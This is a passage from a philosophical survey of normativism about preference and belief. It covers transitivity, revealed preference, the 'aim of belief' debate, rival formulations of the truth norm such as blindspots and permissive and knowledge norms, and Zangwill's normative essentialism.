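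Mamou objects that the test looks in the wrong place for some people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the special option is Rome. She loves the city, but if she went there when she could have stayed at home, she would be homesick. Writing R*m* for Rome after turning down mountaineering and R*h* for Rome after turning down home, we can describe her preferences as

R*m* ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R*h*.

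These are consistent, but she may well fail Dreier's test, since she prefers mountaineering to staying at home in any case. Mamou thinks decision theory takes for granted a description that includes whatever matters to the person. In Leonard Savage's version of the theory, a description must "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". A separate theory has to determine which aspects are relevant.

The comparison between Maurice and Mauricette helps the Humean. Their choices are identical, but different descriptions are right for them because they care about different things. Broome could complain that this makes transitivity too lenient, since it would excuse someone who cared only about whether the place he turned down came earlier in the alphabet. But transitivity would still forbid something, because a third person who made the same choices and cared about neither cowardice nor homesickness,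 nor any other such difference, would have inconsistent preferences.

This reply works only if preferring something involves more than choosing it. Nobody can choose between H*r* and H*m*, so we have to find out what Maurice cares about by other means, such as asking him or noticing how he feels about looking like a coward. Broome's conclusion is therefore right about choices taken alone, but it doesn't follow for preferences understood as states of mind.

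### Preferences as choices

Revealed-preference theorists can't use this reply if they identify preferences with patterns of choice. Their approach goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed states transitivity as the claim that someone who chooses apples over bananas and bananas over cherries chooses apples over cherries. He thinks this is plausibly false as a description of what people do, but much more defensible as a demand of rationality.

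Amartya Sen's example from 1993 shows the difficulty. You are visiting a friend who offers you a choice of two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. Your choices form a cycle if they are described simply as choices of fruit.

A revealed-preference theorist can accept that result and say that "inconsistent" here means only that the choices do not fit a certain model. Or she can add to the description of the options whether you leave your friend the smaller apple. She doesn't need a view about whether politeness is a rational ground for preference, because she can choose the description that best predicts what you do, as one might when training an AI system to learn preferences from behaviour. If she includes politeness, she can predict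 that you will take the big apple when nobody else is going to eat the small one. This method keeps transitivity from being empty without requiring her to say what anyone ought to want. But she also gives up the claim that anything is wrong with a person whose choices are circular.

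## The truth norm for belief, 2000 to 2008

A trader can exploit Maurice's preferences to take his money, but those preferences, unlike beliefs, cannot be false. A false belief seems to be a mistake whatever the believer wants. This makes belief the most promising case for normativism.

In 1970 the British philosopher Bernard Williams remarked that beliefs aim at truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was summing up three modest points: we assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and someone who says "I believe it's raining" is normally claiming, in a guarded way, that it is raining. Later philosophers used the phrase as a metaphor for a single feature that makes belief the attitude it is. Engel (2005) remarks in *Truth and the Aim of Belief* that beliefs don't literally aim at anything. Teleologists take the metaphor to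 mean that the believer, or some part of her mind, has truth as a goal, while normativists take it to mean that beliefs ought to be true.

### What the aim is meant to explain

Both sides hope to explain how belief differs from supposing and imagining. The argument goes like this:

1. Believing, supposing and imagining that it is raining are all ways of treating it as true that it is raining.
2. People can suppose or imagine something false without any fault, and can start or stop whenever they like. A false belief is defective, and people can't pick up or drop beliefs in this way.
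3. So a special connection with truth sets belief apart.

This works only if the three attitudes don't also differ in some other way, such as in whether they guide action. In *On the Aim of Belief* (2000), Velleman denied that only belief guides action. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a set of lecture notes on his paper, goes through his examples. A child imagines that she is an elephant beside a pail of water, and reaches towards a chair, using her arm as a trunk. A man hanging high up in a secure metal cage imagines falling and clings to the bars, though he knows the cage will hold. Velleman thinks imagination moves these people directly, much as belief would.

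People who imagine a bear on the table don't run away, which suggests that imagining and believing move people differently. Velleman replies that their belief that there is no bear stops them. But if imagining and believing move people in the same way, it is hard to see why the belief so reliably overrides the imagining. An anti-normativist can still say that belief has a different role in action from imagining.

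Williams himself was interested in why we can't believe things at will:

1. If I could acquire a belief at will, I could acquire it whether or not it was true, and I would know this.
2. To think of a state of mine as a belief, I must think of it as representing how things are.
3. I can't think of a state in that way if I know that I acquired it regardless of the truth.
4. So I can't knowingly acquire at will a state that I think of as a belief.

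The conclusion allows that someone could bring about a belief and then forget how she did it. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, give a more direct explanation. I can tell myself at will that the numbers in a column add up to 3, and even keep telling myself so. But that isn't judging that they do, because judging is trying to answer a question correctly. Shah and Velleman don't count Pascal as a counterexample, since someone who concludes that believing in God would benefit her must still take steps to bring the belief about.

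There is also the absurdity, which G. E. Moore pointed out, of saying "It is raining but I don't believe it". This isn't a contradiction, because it may be raining while I think it is dry. One explanation is:

1. Someone who says that it is raining commits herself to its being true that it is raining.
2. To believe that it is raining is, in part, to be committed to the same thing.
3. So someone who says "It is raining but I don't believe it" takes on a commitment and denies that she has it.

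An anti-normativist has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require any norm on the belief. People who speak sincerely express what they believe, so the speaker expresses a belief and then denies having it.

People do have thoughts of this form. Shah and Velleman describe a passenger who concludes from her reasoning that her plane won't crash but finds that she still believes it will. They think she is irrational because her phobia has overridden her reasoning. Fileva, in *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?*, is more lenient about a boy in *The Brothers Karamazov* who lies on a railway track after checking that a train will pass safely over him, and faints when it comes. Fileva thinks it would be unreasonable to expect him to have no doubts left.

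None of these arguments shows whether belief has a goal or is subject to a norm. If a believer's mind has the goal of accepting only truths, that goal would distinguish belief from imagining and prevent her from believing at will, just as a norm might.

### Belief as acceptance with a goal

In 2000 Velleman was a teleologist. He used "accepting" for what believing, supposing and imagining have in common, and defined belief in two steps:

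To accept that *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires and wishes if *p* were true.

To believe that *p* is to accept that *p* with the aim of accepting it only if it is true.

Sometimes a person aims at the truth intentionally, as when she tries to work out who committed a crime. More often, the aim belongs to a system in her mind that evolution or training has shaped to track the truth, as when she sees that it is raining.

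Velleman considered other goals for belief and rejected them. If belief aimed at knowledge, we couldn't explain why a lucky true belief is correct, and if it aimed at success in action, we couldn't explain why a useful false belief is incorrect.

If Velleman's definition is right, we can explain correctness without norms. The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates this with the philosopity Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen's comparison between believing and concealing something. To conceal a letter is, in part, to have the goal that nobody will find it. If somebody finds it, the attempt has failed by its own standard, whether or not anyone ought to have concealed the letter. Similarly, a false belief would be a failure because the believer's mind was trying to avoid it.

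The definition has counterexamples. A history teacher asks her pupils to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as they can. They accept only what they take to be true, but imagining the battle is still not believing anything about it. And we may have evolved to overestimate our popularity or to see predators that aren't there. Velleman replies that other influences can affect a belief as long as systems that track the truth also affect it.

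Fileva thinks some beliefs don't aim at truth at all. A gravely ill patient may believe that she will recover, partly because she wants to and partly because she thinks optimism will help. In Fileva's view, this belief aims at recovery. Evidence still limits it, since the patient can't rationally believe that she has already recovered, but that doesn't make truth its aim. Similarly, the law limits what I can do on a walk, but I don't go out with the additional aim of doing something legal. Velleman could accept the patient's belief as one that evidence only partly controls, but the weaker the control, the less reason we have to call truth its aim.

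Velleman later gave up the idea that a belief's correctness comes from its aim. Shah persuaded him that how our minds control an attitude doesn't determine how the attitude ought to turn out.

### Correctness as the basic norm

Ralph Wedgwood, in *The Aim of Belief* (2002), took Williams's phrase to be entirely about norms. His fundamental norm is that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true. He holds that this is part of the essence of belief, not just of our concept of it. (Philosophers disagree about how to turn "correct" into an "ought".)

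Wedgwood also thinks that this norm explains the norms of rational belief, such as the norm of believing what the evidence supports. His explanation is roughly:

1. Beliefs are correct if they are true and incorrect if they are false.
2. Nobody can simply pick out the truths. We can only follow rules for forming beliefs.
3. So someone who is to have correct beliefs, other than by luck, must follow rules that it is rational for her to think reliable.
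4. The norms of rational belief tell us to follow such rules.

This view has the attractive consequence that a belief can be correct but irrational. If a woman believes without any evidence that a certain horse will win, and it does, her belief is correct, but it is irrational because she was right by luck. Shah and Velleman give a further reason to put truth first. Mathematical proof, everyday induction and medical testing have little in common as methods, and it is hard to explain why they are all relevant to what we should believe except by saying that they tend to lead to the truth.

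Boghossian (2003, *The Normativity of Content*) agrees that the truth norm grounds the norms of evidence, but admits that it has proved extremely difficult to say exactly how. One difficulty is that Wedgwood's explanation seems to need a further principle, that someone who ought to achieve something ought to use means she rationally thinks reliable. This resembles the requirement to intend the means to one's ends, and Kolodny and Broome doubted that we have any reason to obey that requirement as such. A teleologist can also use Wedgwood's explanation, because if truth is the goal, following the evidence is the way to reach it.

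### Transparency

Shah looked for something that only a norm could explain. *How Truth Governs Belief* (2003) starts from what happens when people ask themselves whether to believe something. In Shah and Velleman's example, a president says that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, and a listener wonders, "Should I believe that?" She then finds herself asking whether Iraq has such weapons, and the answer settles what to believe. She does not need the further premise that it is good to believe the truth. Shah calls this transparency. Supposing is different, because finding out that Iraq has no such weapons doesn't settle whether to suppose, for the sake of argument, that it does.

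Shah argues that teleologists can't explain this. If only evidence can influence a belief, they can explain why the listener considers nothing else, but then wishful thinking can't produce beliefs. A man convinced, against the evidence, that his novel is a masterpiece would not really believe it. If other things can influence a belief too, the man can believe it, but then it is unclear why the listener can't also count the comfort of trusting the president as a reason to believe him.

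Shah's own explanation, as the lecture notes *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011) set it out, appeals to the concept of belief:

1. Someone who asks whether to believe that *p* is using the concept of belief.
2. It is part of this concept that a belief is correct if and only if it is true.
3. So she already accepts truth as the standard for the belief she is considering.
4. So for her the question whether to believe that *p* becomes the question whether *p*.

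This allows for wishful thinking, because the novelist need not ask himself whether to believe that his book is a masterpiece. If he does ask, his vanity may still influence the answer without his noticing, but he can't openly treat his vanity as a reason. Toddlers can also have beliefs on this view, even though they lack the concept of belief and so never ask what to believe.

Shah and Velleman allow one apparent exception. If I add up a long column of numbers and get 1,234, I may say that I won't *believe* the total until I have checked it, and whether checking is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. In their view, I have already accepted the total and am now deciding whether to treat it as a belief or as a hypothesis.

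The argument is about the concept of belief, so an anti-normativist about belief itself could accept it. On their joint account, the only descriptive condition for being a belief is being an acceptance that responds to some extent to evidence. Calling a state a belief also applies the truth norm to it, which they understand in an expressivist way, much as Gibbard understands claims about meaning. They describe someone who has long regarded another philosopher as an adversary. This view has survived some occasions that could have disproved it, but it also spurs him to work harder. They think that no fact settles whether it is a belief or a useful fantasy, and that he has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth. They suspect that psychologists who study belief study only the descriptive part. If so, psychologists can describe those states completely without a norm.

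### Explaining transparency without a norm

Norms may also be unable to explain transparency, because people can recognize a norm and still ask whether to follow it. Someone who knows she ought to keep a promise may wonder whether she will, but the listener can't decide that the president's claim is false and then wonder whether to believe it anyway. Steglich-Petersen first made this objection in 2006 and restates it in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief* (2013).

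Toribio (2013), in *Is There an ‘Ought’ in Belief?*, adds a comparison with assertion. Suppose the concept of assertion includes the norm that one ought to assert only truths. People can still lie, and a lie is an assertion. So even if the concept of belief includes a truth norm, that doesn't explain why nobody can deliberately believe what she takes to be false.

In 2006 Steglich-Petersen explained transparency by the believer's aim. On his account, to deliberate about whether to believe something is to aim to accept it only if it is true. If the listener treated comfort as relevant, she would no longer be deliberating about whether to believe, just as someone who wants a letter to be found is no longer trying to conceal it. This avoids Shah's dilemma, because her aim controls only her conscious deliberation. Beliefs she forms in other ways can be less responsive to the truth, and her deliberation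 may go wrong without her noticing.

David Owens objected in 2003 that belief doesn't have an aim in the ordinary sense. We can weigh an ordinary aim against others, as when a stamp collector misses an auction to go to a wedding. But someone offered money to believe that it is raining can't decide that the money matters more than the truth. Steglich-Petersen can reply that anyone who puts the money first has started asking a different question, such as whether having the belief would be useful.

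By 2013 he thought that his explanation and Shah's shared a mistaken assumption, that the listener considers only the truth because she knows that the attitude in question is belief. She can ask herself whether it would be pleasant to believe in life after death, and even conclude that she would be better off believing it, but this doesn't lead directly to the belief. If she instead asks whether there *is* life after death, without thinking about belief at all, the pleasantness of the idea can't openly settle that question either. If the same thing happens when people aren't using the concept of belief, that concept probably doesn't explain it.

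This is the strongest objection to Shah's argument, because it accepts the observation but removes the reason to appeal to the concept of belief. Shah could reply that anyone who seriously tries to settle whether there is life after death is already deliberating about what to believe, and he and Velleman say something similar. But they explain this by the aim of the reasoning, which is to answer the question correctly, and a teleologist can use the same explanation.

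### Engel on the norm and its regulation

In *Belief and Normativity*, Pascal Engel (2007) defends the truth norm against critics who say that it only states what belief is and can't guide anyone. He distinguishes the norm's content, that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, from how the norm regulates belief in people's minds. We can't infer the second from the first, just as we can't tell from a law how officials will apply it. The norm regulates belief mainly through transparency, when people think about what to believe.

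The two must still be connected in some way. Engel requires that people can comply with the norm and that others can criticize those who don't. If I find out that one of my beliefs is false, I ought normally to give it up, and you can criticize me if I keep it.

Engel uses the distinction to answer Steglich-Petersen, arguing that people can violate the norm. He holds that the norm necessarily motivates people only when they are consciously deliberating. Otherwise they often disregard it, and a self-deceived person may even consider the norm and fail to follow it, much as a weak-willed person fails to do what she thinks best.

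This is a good answer to the charge that nobody could break the truth norm, because wishful thinkers break it whenever their wishes lead them to believe something false. It is a weaker answer to the transparency objection, which is that a norm doesn't explain why people can't knowingly set the truth aside in conscious deliberation. Engel agrees that they can't. He has shown that the truth norm is compatible with how people form beliefs, but he needs something other than transparency as evidence that the norm exists. The best candidate is our practice of criticizing false beliefs, though the critics can reply that we criticize such beliefs because they are harmful or careless.

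### From belief to content

Boghossian asks whether the truth norm also shows that content is normative. He first needs a test for normativity that some facts fail. If the climber George Mallory reached the summit of Everest, it is permissible to believe that he did. Every fact has an implication like this about what people may believe, so having one can't be enough to make a fact normative.

Boghossian therefore proposes a stricter test, on which a statement is normative only if understanding it requires understanding the norm. Someone can understand the statement that Mallory reached the summit without any idea of what people may or ought to do. But Boghossian thinks that understanding what it is for Ebenezer to *believe* that Mallory reached the summit requires understanding that Ebenezer ought to believe it only if it is true.

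He doesn't think the same holds of language. I can mean addition by "plus" and deliberately say something false, and I have still made an assertion. If I ought to say "125", that is only because I want to tell the truth. The truth norm on belief doesn't depend on what I want, so thoughts offer Boghossian a better route than words do. His argument is then:

1. Nobody can understand what it is to believe something without understanding that one ought to believe it only if it is true.
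2. Nobody can understand what it is for a state to have a content without understanding belief.
3. So nobody can understand what it is for a state to have a content without understanding an "ought".

The argument depends most on its second premise, because without it the norm might come entirely from the attitude. Speaks (2009), in *The Normativity of Content and ‘the Frege Point’*, says that as a boy he daydreamed that he would one day write a paper about the normativity of content, and that he now believes he has written one. The daydream and the belief have the same content, since he can say that his daydream came true. His belief is incorrect if he has not written such a paper, but there was no correct daydream for him to have. Speaks concludes that the norm comes from believing. Boghossian can accept the example and still say that we understand what daydreams are about only because we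 understand beliefs.

Boghossian's claim that we couldn't understand wanting unless we already understood believing is doubtful, because young children seem to master the idea of wanting first. A child who sees that her brother wants the last biscuit appears to know what his desire is about before she has any grasp of what it is for a belief to be mistaken. Boghossian could reply that she doesn't yet fully understand desire, but he would then have to show that a full understanding requires both the concept of belief and the norm on belief. Even if he succeeded, his conclusion would be about how we understand content, and it wouldn't follow that a norm helps to give any state its content.

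### Shah on intention

In *How Action Governs Intention* (2008), Shah argued that intention is transparent too:

1. Someone deliberating about whether to *intend* to do something can answer only by considering whether to *do* it.
2. The best explanation is that it is part of the concept of intention that, roughly, an intention is correct only if one ought to do what one intends.
3. So only reasons for doing something can be reasons for intending to do it.

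This would explain why, in Kavka's puzzle, the offer of a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin can't get anyone to form that intention. The money is a reason to want the intention but not a reason to drink. The norm also differs from Bratman's coherence requirements. A man who plans to poison his uncle may have coherent plans, but his intention is incorrect because he ought not to poison anyone.

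A teleologist can again explain this without appealing to a norm. If the point of forming an intention is to settle what to do, we would expect people to form one by considering what to do.

The first premise is also less secure than its counterpart for belief. O'Brien's example was a woman who judges that she shouldn't go to the pub and intends to go anyway. If "whether to do it" means "whether I ought to do it", she has answered no and still formed the intention. If it just means "shall I do it?", then answering yes is already forming the intention, which leaves nothing for a norm to explain. Shah could compare her to a wishful thinker, whose belief also isn't held to the standard she would apply if she thought about it. But the woman may have thought carefully before deciding to go, whereas nobody decides after careful thought to believe something they have just found to be false.

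## Attempts to state the truth norm, from 2007

Wedgwood, Boghossian and Shah agreed that a belief is correct only if it is true, but it is hard to say what this implies about what anyone ought to believe. In *Does thought imply ought?* (2007), Bykvist and Hattiangadi rejected all the obvious answers, arguing that some require the impossible and others nothing at all. They concluded that belief is not normative by nature.

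### Versions with "ought"

As before, O means "she ought to see to it that" and B(p) means "she believes that p". The simplest version of the norm is:

O(B(p)) if and only if p.

This requires her to believe every truth, which nobody could do. Some truths are too long to grasp, such as the one formed by joining all the truths about last year's weather with "and". If "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to believe that one. Other truths are easy to grasp but hardly worth believing, such as the number of blades of grass on a lawn. Shackel (2014), in *The Nought Belief Paradox*, mentions a possible defence, that the norm describes an ideal believer, who would believe even the trivial truths. But this leaves open what the norm requires of people with finite minds.

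Boghossian kept only half of the norm:

If O(B(p)), then p.

If p is false, this norm implies not-O(B(p)), which means that a person has no duty to believe p. If p is true, it implies nothing. The norm therefore doesn't forbid believing falsehoods, because a ban would be O(not-B(p)), a duty not to believe p. Having no duty to eat the last biscuit, for example, doesn't give me a duty to leave it. Likewise, a woman who believes that her meeting is on Thursday, when it is on Wednesday, does not violate this norm.

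We could also give "ought" wide scope:

O(B(p) if and only if p).

On the wide-scope version, a believer ought to make her belief and the facts agree, which she can do by changing either one. If I falsely believe that my neighbour's fence is broken, I could comply by breaking it. For the same reason, the truth of p never implies that she ought to believe p. Swindlehurst, in *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*, takes this to be the essence of Bykvist and Hattiangadi's objection to wide scope. This version also sometimes demands the impossible, because nobody can believe a truth of arithmetic that is too long to grasp, or make it false.

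Wedgwood suggested limiting the norm to what a person considers:

If she considers whether p, then: O(B(p)) if and only if p.

Nobody can consider a proposition too complex to grasp, and few people wonder about blades of grass, so Bykvist and Hattiangadi needed a different kind of counterexample to reject this version.

### Truths that nobody can truly believe

They found one in the sentence "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". This is true if a shower has just begun and nobody has noticed. Following Roy Sorensen, they call such propositions "blindspots". A blindspot can be true, but it can't be true while the person believes it:

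p is possible, but "p and B(p)" is not.

Suppose that the shower has begun and a woman indoors considers the proposition.

1. The proposition is true, so by Wedgwood's version she ought to believe it.
2. If she believes it, she believes, among other things, that it is raining.
3. Then it is no longer true that nobody believes that it is raining.
4. So the proposition is now false, and she no longer has a duty to believe it.

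She can form the belief, but not while she still has the duty. Bykvist and Hattiangadi think such a duty is as objectionable as a duty to do the impossible. They say that if someone ought to do something, it must be possible for her to do it while she still ought to.

The norm is consistent here, and the woman can escape her duty, though she can't fulfil it. If she looks out of the window and comes to believe that it is raining, the blindspot becomes false and the duty disappears, much as Hanson's chess player escapes her duties by leaving the game.

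The obvious repair is to apply the norm only to propositions that a person can truly believe, and to add that she ought not to believe any others. *Unbelievable Thoughts and Doxastic Oughts* (Podlaskowski 2010) sets out Bykvist and Hattiangadi's reply. If it is raining and nobody believes that it is, a person can truly believe that it is raining, and she can truly believe that nobody believes it, as long as she doesn't believe both. Both propositions are true, so she ought to believe each of them. If people who ought to believe two things ought also to believe their conjunction, she ought to believe the blindspot, that it is raining and nobody believes that it is, even though the added clause implies that she ought not to.

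Podlaskowski rejects the principle about conjunctions except where the person can also truly believe the conjunction. This is reasonable, since similar principles fail elsewhere. In a thousand-ticket lottery, for example, someone may reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. The woman still has two duties that she can't fulfil together, but once she believes that it is raining, the other duty no longer applies.

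| Version | Formula | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | O(B(p)) if and only if p | Truths too complex to grasp |
| "Only if" | If O(B(p)), then p | Any false belief, since it forbids none |
| Wide scope | O(B(p) if and only if p) | Truths that nobody can grasp or change |
| Considered | If she considers whether p: O(B(p)) if and only if p | "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" |
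| Truly believable | The same, but only if she can truly believe p | The two halves of that sentence, believed together |

### Permission instead of duty

Whiting, in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, thinks that "ought" was the wrong word to begin with. It is correct to move a rook sideways in chess, but this means only that a player may do it. He proposes:

She may believe p if and only if p.

Raleigh, in *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, independently arrived at an equivalent norm:

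O(not-B(p)) if and only if p is false.

They are equivalent because "she may" means "it is not the case that she ought not to". Unlike Boghossian's version, this one forbids false beliefs. It also permits people to believe truths too complex for them to grasp, but this is harmless because "may" doesn't imply "can", just as no rule forbids people to jump over the moon even though they can't.

Blindspots still produce an odd result. While it is raining unnoticed, the norm permits the woman to believe the blindspot, but if she does, the norm no longer permits that belief. It is as if a sign said that people may sit on a bench only while it is empty. Whiting admits that there is something "fishy" about such a permission, but the woman can easily comply with the norm by not believing the blindspot. He also points out that believing it would be incoherent, which is a worse fault than being wrong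 about the weather and one we shouldn't expect a truth norm to explain.

A more serious problem comes from the ban on false beliefs. Wei (2019), in *The Permissible Norm of Truth and "Ought Implies Can"*, argues that some people can't give up a false belief. A patient with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced a close relative, and may be unable to stop believing it. If she is, and "ought" implies "can", then it isn't true that she ought not to believe it. Whiting replaced "ought" with "may" because of this same principle. Wei adds that the problem also affects Wedgwood's version, because the patient presumably considers what she believes.

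Whiting had replied to a similar case that "can" in the principle means what is humanly possible, and that a state nobody could give up might not be a belief. Wei objects that this last point assumes normativism, since the patient's state may influence her thoughts and actions just as a belief would. Wei's example of the ancient Greeks is weaker than the delusion. They had evidence that the morning star and the evening star were different bodies, but they could presumably have suspended judgement. We could say that giving up the delusion is humanly possible because other people could do it, but the patient still couldn't.

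Suppose that my evidence makes it 95 per cent likely that a train is on time. Under the permissive norm, I have a 5 per cent chance of violating the norm if I believe that the train is on time, and no chance if I suspend judgement. Carr concludes in *Against the Truth Norm* that anyone guided only by a ban on false beliefs should believe nothing at all. Raleigh welcomes the fact that his norm never obliges anyone to form a belief, because he separates theoretical from practical rationality. But normativists wanted the truth norm to explain why we should follow the evidence, and the permissive version on its own supports ignoring even very good evidence.

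### Restoring a duty to believe

Alexander Greenberg concludes that the norm must sometimes require belief. He defends a version that Conor McHugh had discussed without endorsing:

If she has some attitude to whether p, then: O(B(p)) if and only if p.

An attitude here means believing p, disbelieving it or suspending judgement. Greenberg prefers this version to Wedgwood's because it also covers people who avoid thinking about something. For example, a company director has strong evidence in the accounts that a friend is stealing from the firm, but she never lets herself consider it and keeps praising his work. Wedgwood's version gives her no duty to believe that he is stealing, but Greenberg's does, because we can't explain her behaviour without supposing that she disbelieves it or has suspended judgement.

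Greenberg accepts that his norm sometimes requires belief in a true blindspot. But nobody trying to comply would form such a belief. If the woman believes the blindspot, she is certain to violate the norm, whereas if she doesn't, she violates it only if the blindspot is true. He thinks principles like Bykvist and Hattiangadi's are meant to exclude norms that would lead people to attempt something they can't achieve, and that this norm never would.

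The drawback is that Greenberg's norm can require a belief that a sensible person would not form. A quiz player who has no idea who won a bronze medal in 1988 suspends judgement, and without evidence she can do no better. Yet under Greenberg's norm she ought to believe the right answer. This is acceptable if the norm describes how her beliefs would ideally be, but it is strange to call believing the right answer a duty.

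### Good and bad beliefs

In 2012 McHugh proposed that the norm should say what is good, and leave open what anyone ought to do:

If she believes p, her belief is good if p is true and bad if p is false.

This doesn't require anyone to believe long conjunctions or anything else. It also gives the right result about blindspots, because anyone who believed one would have a false belief, and therefore a bad one.

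Greenberg and Cowie (2017), in *Is the Norm on Belief Evaluative?*, reply that a norm with "ought" can do just as well if we word it carefully. To deal with blindspots, we can ask whether the belief *would* be true if she had it. But this creates a new problem. A tennis player will win if she believes that she will win, because the belief gives her confidence, and she will lose if she believes that she will lose. Either belief would be true, so it seems that she ought to have both. McHugh himself had described a formula that avoids this:

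If she has some attitude to whether p, then:

O(B(p)) if p is true and her belief that p would be true

O(not-B(p)) if her belief that p would be false.

The tennis player no longer has a duty to talk herself into believing she will win, because it isn't already true that she will. The woman indoors ought not to believe the blindspot, because her belief would be false.

McHugh thought this formula was too complicated to guide anybody's thinking. Greenberg and Cowie answer that his own norm can't guide belief without a principle connecting good beliefs with what one ought to believe, and adding that principle brings the complications back. Consequentialists in ethics, who judge actions by their results, have a similar problem, since they must explain how good results determine what we ought to do. If McHugh says his norm is only a standard, not a procedure for forming beliefs, defenders of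 an "ought" norm can say the same about theirs.

This is a good reply to McHugh's argument from simplicity, but it doesn't help with Wei's patient. The longer formula still implies that she ought not to believe in the impostor, whereas McHugh's norm implies only that her belief is bad. So his version has an advantage, though not the one he claimed. In later work McHugh replaced "good" with "fitting", which Greenberg and Cowie think is no simpler.

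### Knowledge instead of truth

Other normativists think people ought to believe what they know. Swindlehurst begins with:

O(B(p)) if and only if she knows that p.

Nobody can know a blindspot or a truth too complex to grasp, so this version doesn't require belief in either. But nobody can know something without believing it, so anyone who has this duty has already fulfilled it. If "ought" implies the possibility of violation, it isn't a duty. When she doesn't know that p, the formula again implies only that she has no duty to believe p, and not that she ought not to. Swindlehurst therefore defends a version that Hattiangadi had considered and rejected:

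If she considers whether p, then:

O(B(p)) if she is in a position to know that p

O(not-B(p)) if she is not.

A person is in a position to know something when she would know it if she believed it. She is never in a position to know a blindspot, so the norm correctly implies that she ought not to believe it.

A drawback of this version is that it requires an unusual logic. Swindlehurst borrows an example from Sven Rosenkranz, in which someone is alone with a bougainvillea that has exactly seven blossoms. A storm is about to hit, and she knows she is too uninterested ever to count the blossoms. She is in a position to know that there are seven, and in a position to know that nobody will ever know this, but she can't know both together. So being in a position to know doesn't obey the usual laws of the logic of knowledge, and Swindlehurst leaves open what should replace them. The norm also rules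 out some true beliefs. Wedgwood counted the belief of the woman who guessed the winning horse as correct, but on this version she ought not to have it.

Shackel describes a paradox for both truth and knowledge norms. The paradox for the simple truth norm uses the proposition "It is not the case that this proposition ought to be believed". If the proposition is true, the norm implies that it ought to be believed, which makes it false. If it is false, the norm implies that it is not the case that it ought to be believed, which makes it true. For the knowledge norm, Shackel derives a contradiction from the assumption that someone knows the norm. These results resemble the paradox of "This sentence is false", which hasn't persuaded people to give up the idea of truth, so they are weak evidence against norms of belief in particular.

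### Beliefs that change the facts

Carr objects that every way of interpreting a norm to believe all and only truths gives unacceptable verdicts about what someone ought to believe, even someone with unlimited mental powers. The problem comes from truths that depend on what the person believes. Suppose you don't know tomorrow's winning lottery numbers. What would your beliefs be like if they were as they ought to be?

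One answer is that you would believe everything that is true of your actual situation. That includes the winning numbers and the fact that you have no belief about what they are. But if you believed both, you would have a false belief about yourself. Another answer is that you would be omniscient, whatever else was true. But an omniscient person could live in a world without cats, so on this reading it isn't true that you ought to believe there are cats.

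Carr then tries the proposal that you ought to believe what you would believe in the nearest situation in which you are omniscient. In that situation you might tell your mother the winning lottery numbers, and you would believe that you were going to. So you ought to believe this now, although it is false. If you would instead keep the numbers to yourself, you ought to believe that you are oddly secretive. If your omniscience would last only a moment, you ought to believe that you are about to forget almost everything. We can't avoid these results by leaving out beliefs about beliefs, because whether someone is secretive or generous depends partly on what she believes.

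A normativist could say that you ought to believe the winning numbers and ought to believe that you have no belief about them, but deny that you therefore ought to believe both. Carr objects that the norm would then no longer describe an ideal set of beliefs against which to measure people's actual beliefs. This matters to philosophers who explain rationality as getting as close to the truth as possible. But normativists about belief need only a standard by which each false belief is a mistake, and such a standard doesn't have to describe a person who makes no mistakes. Carr also thinks that true beliefs can be valuable even if nobody ought to have them.

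### Wording or idea

McHugh and Whiting, in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, point out that a norm may exist even if philosophers have failed to formulate it. Philosophers haven't agreed on the principles of ethics either, but few people conclude that there are none. Carr draws the opposite lesson from the long search for a definition of knowledge, which is that a simple formula this hard to find probably doesn't exist.

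The repairs suggest that the problem is partly in the wording. The formula that Greenberg and Cowie defend handles blindspots and truths too complex to grasp, though it is long. But every version that uses "ought" faces other difficulties. If the norm forbids false beliefs, it applies even to people who can't give theirs up. If it only forbids false beliefs, the safest policy is to believe nothing. If it also requires true beliefs, people have duties that they have no way of knowing how to fulfil. These difficulties arise because people can't check directly whether their beliefs are true. They count against the idea that a belief's truth or falsity is enough to determine what someone ought to do, but not against the idea that a false belief is a mistake, or a bad belief to have.

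Bykvist and Hattiangadi's conclusion about the nature of belief goes too far because, as McHugh and Whiting note, a normativist can hold that belief is by nature subject to some other norm, such as one about evidence. Even a flawless statement of the truth norm would not have proved normativism, since a norm can apply to every belief without being part of what a belief is.

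## Rational requirements as part of what attitudes are, 2005 to 2011

Some normativists hold that an attitude by nature places demands on the person's other attitudes, and they do not rely on the truth norm. Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, calls the relation between a belief and the facts "vertical" and relations among one person's attitudes "horizontal". He bases his view, which he calls normative essentialism, only on the horizontal relations. Wanting a glass of water makes it rational to intend to get one, and seeming to see a dagger makes it rational to believe that a dagger is there. Zangwill thinks that a state without this effect would not be a desire or a visual experience.

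These norms can be outweighed. A man who knows he is hallucinating a dagger should not believe it is there, but his experience still counts somewhat in favour of believing it. Unlike Davidson, Zangwill doesn't think people must be largely rational to have attitudes. He compares irrational people to burglars, who have a duty not to steal even if they have no disposition to respect it.

An attitude's nature can also depend on what it does *not* make rational. Imagining a dagger doesn't make it rational to believe in one. But other attitudes, such as hoping, also lack this effect, so this alone doesn't set imagining apart. Zangwill suggests that supposition has a positive role in combination with beliefs. For example, someone who supposes that there is a largest prime number and derives a contradiction can rationally conclude that there isn't one.

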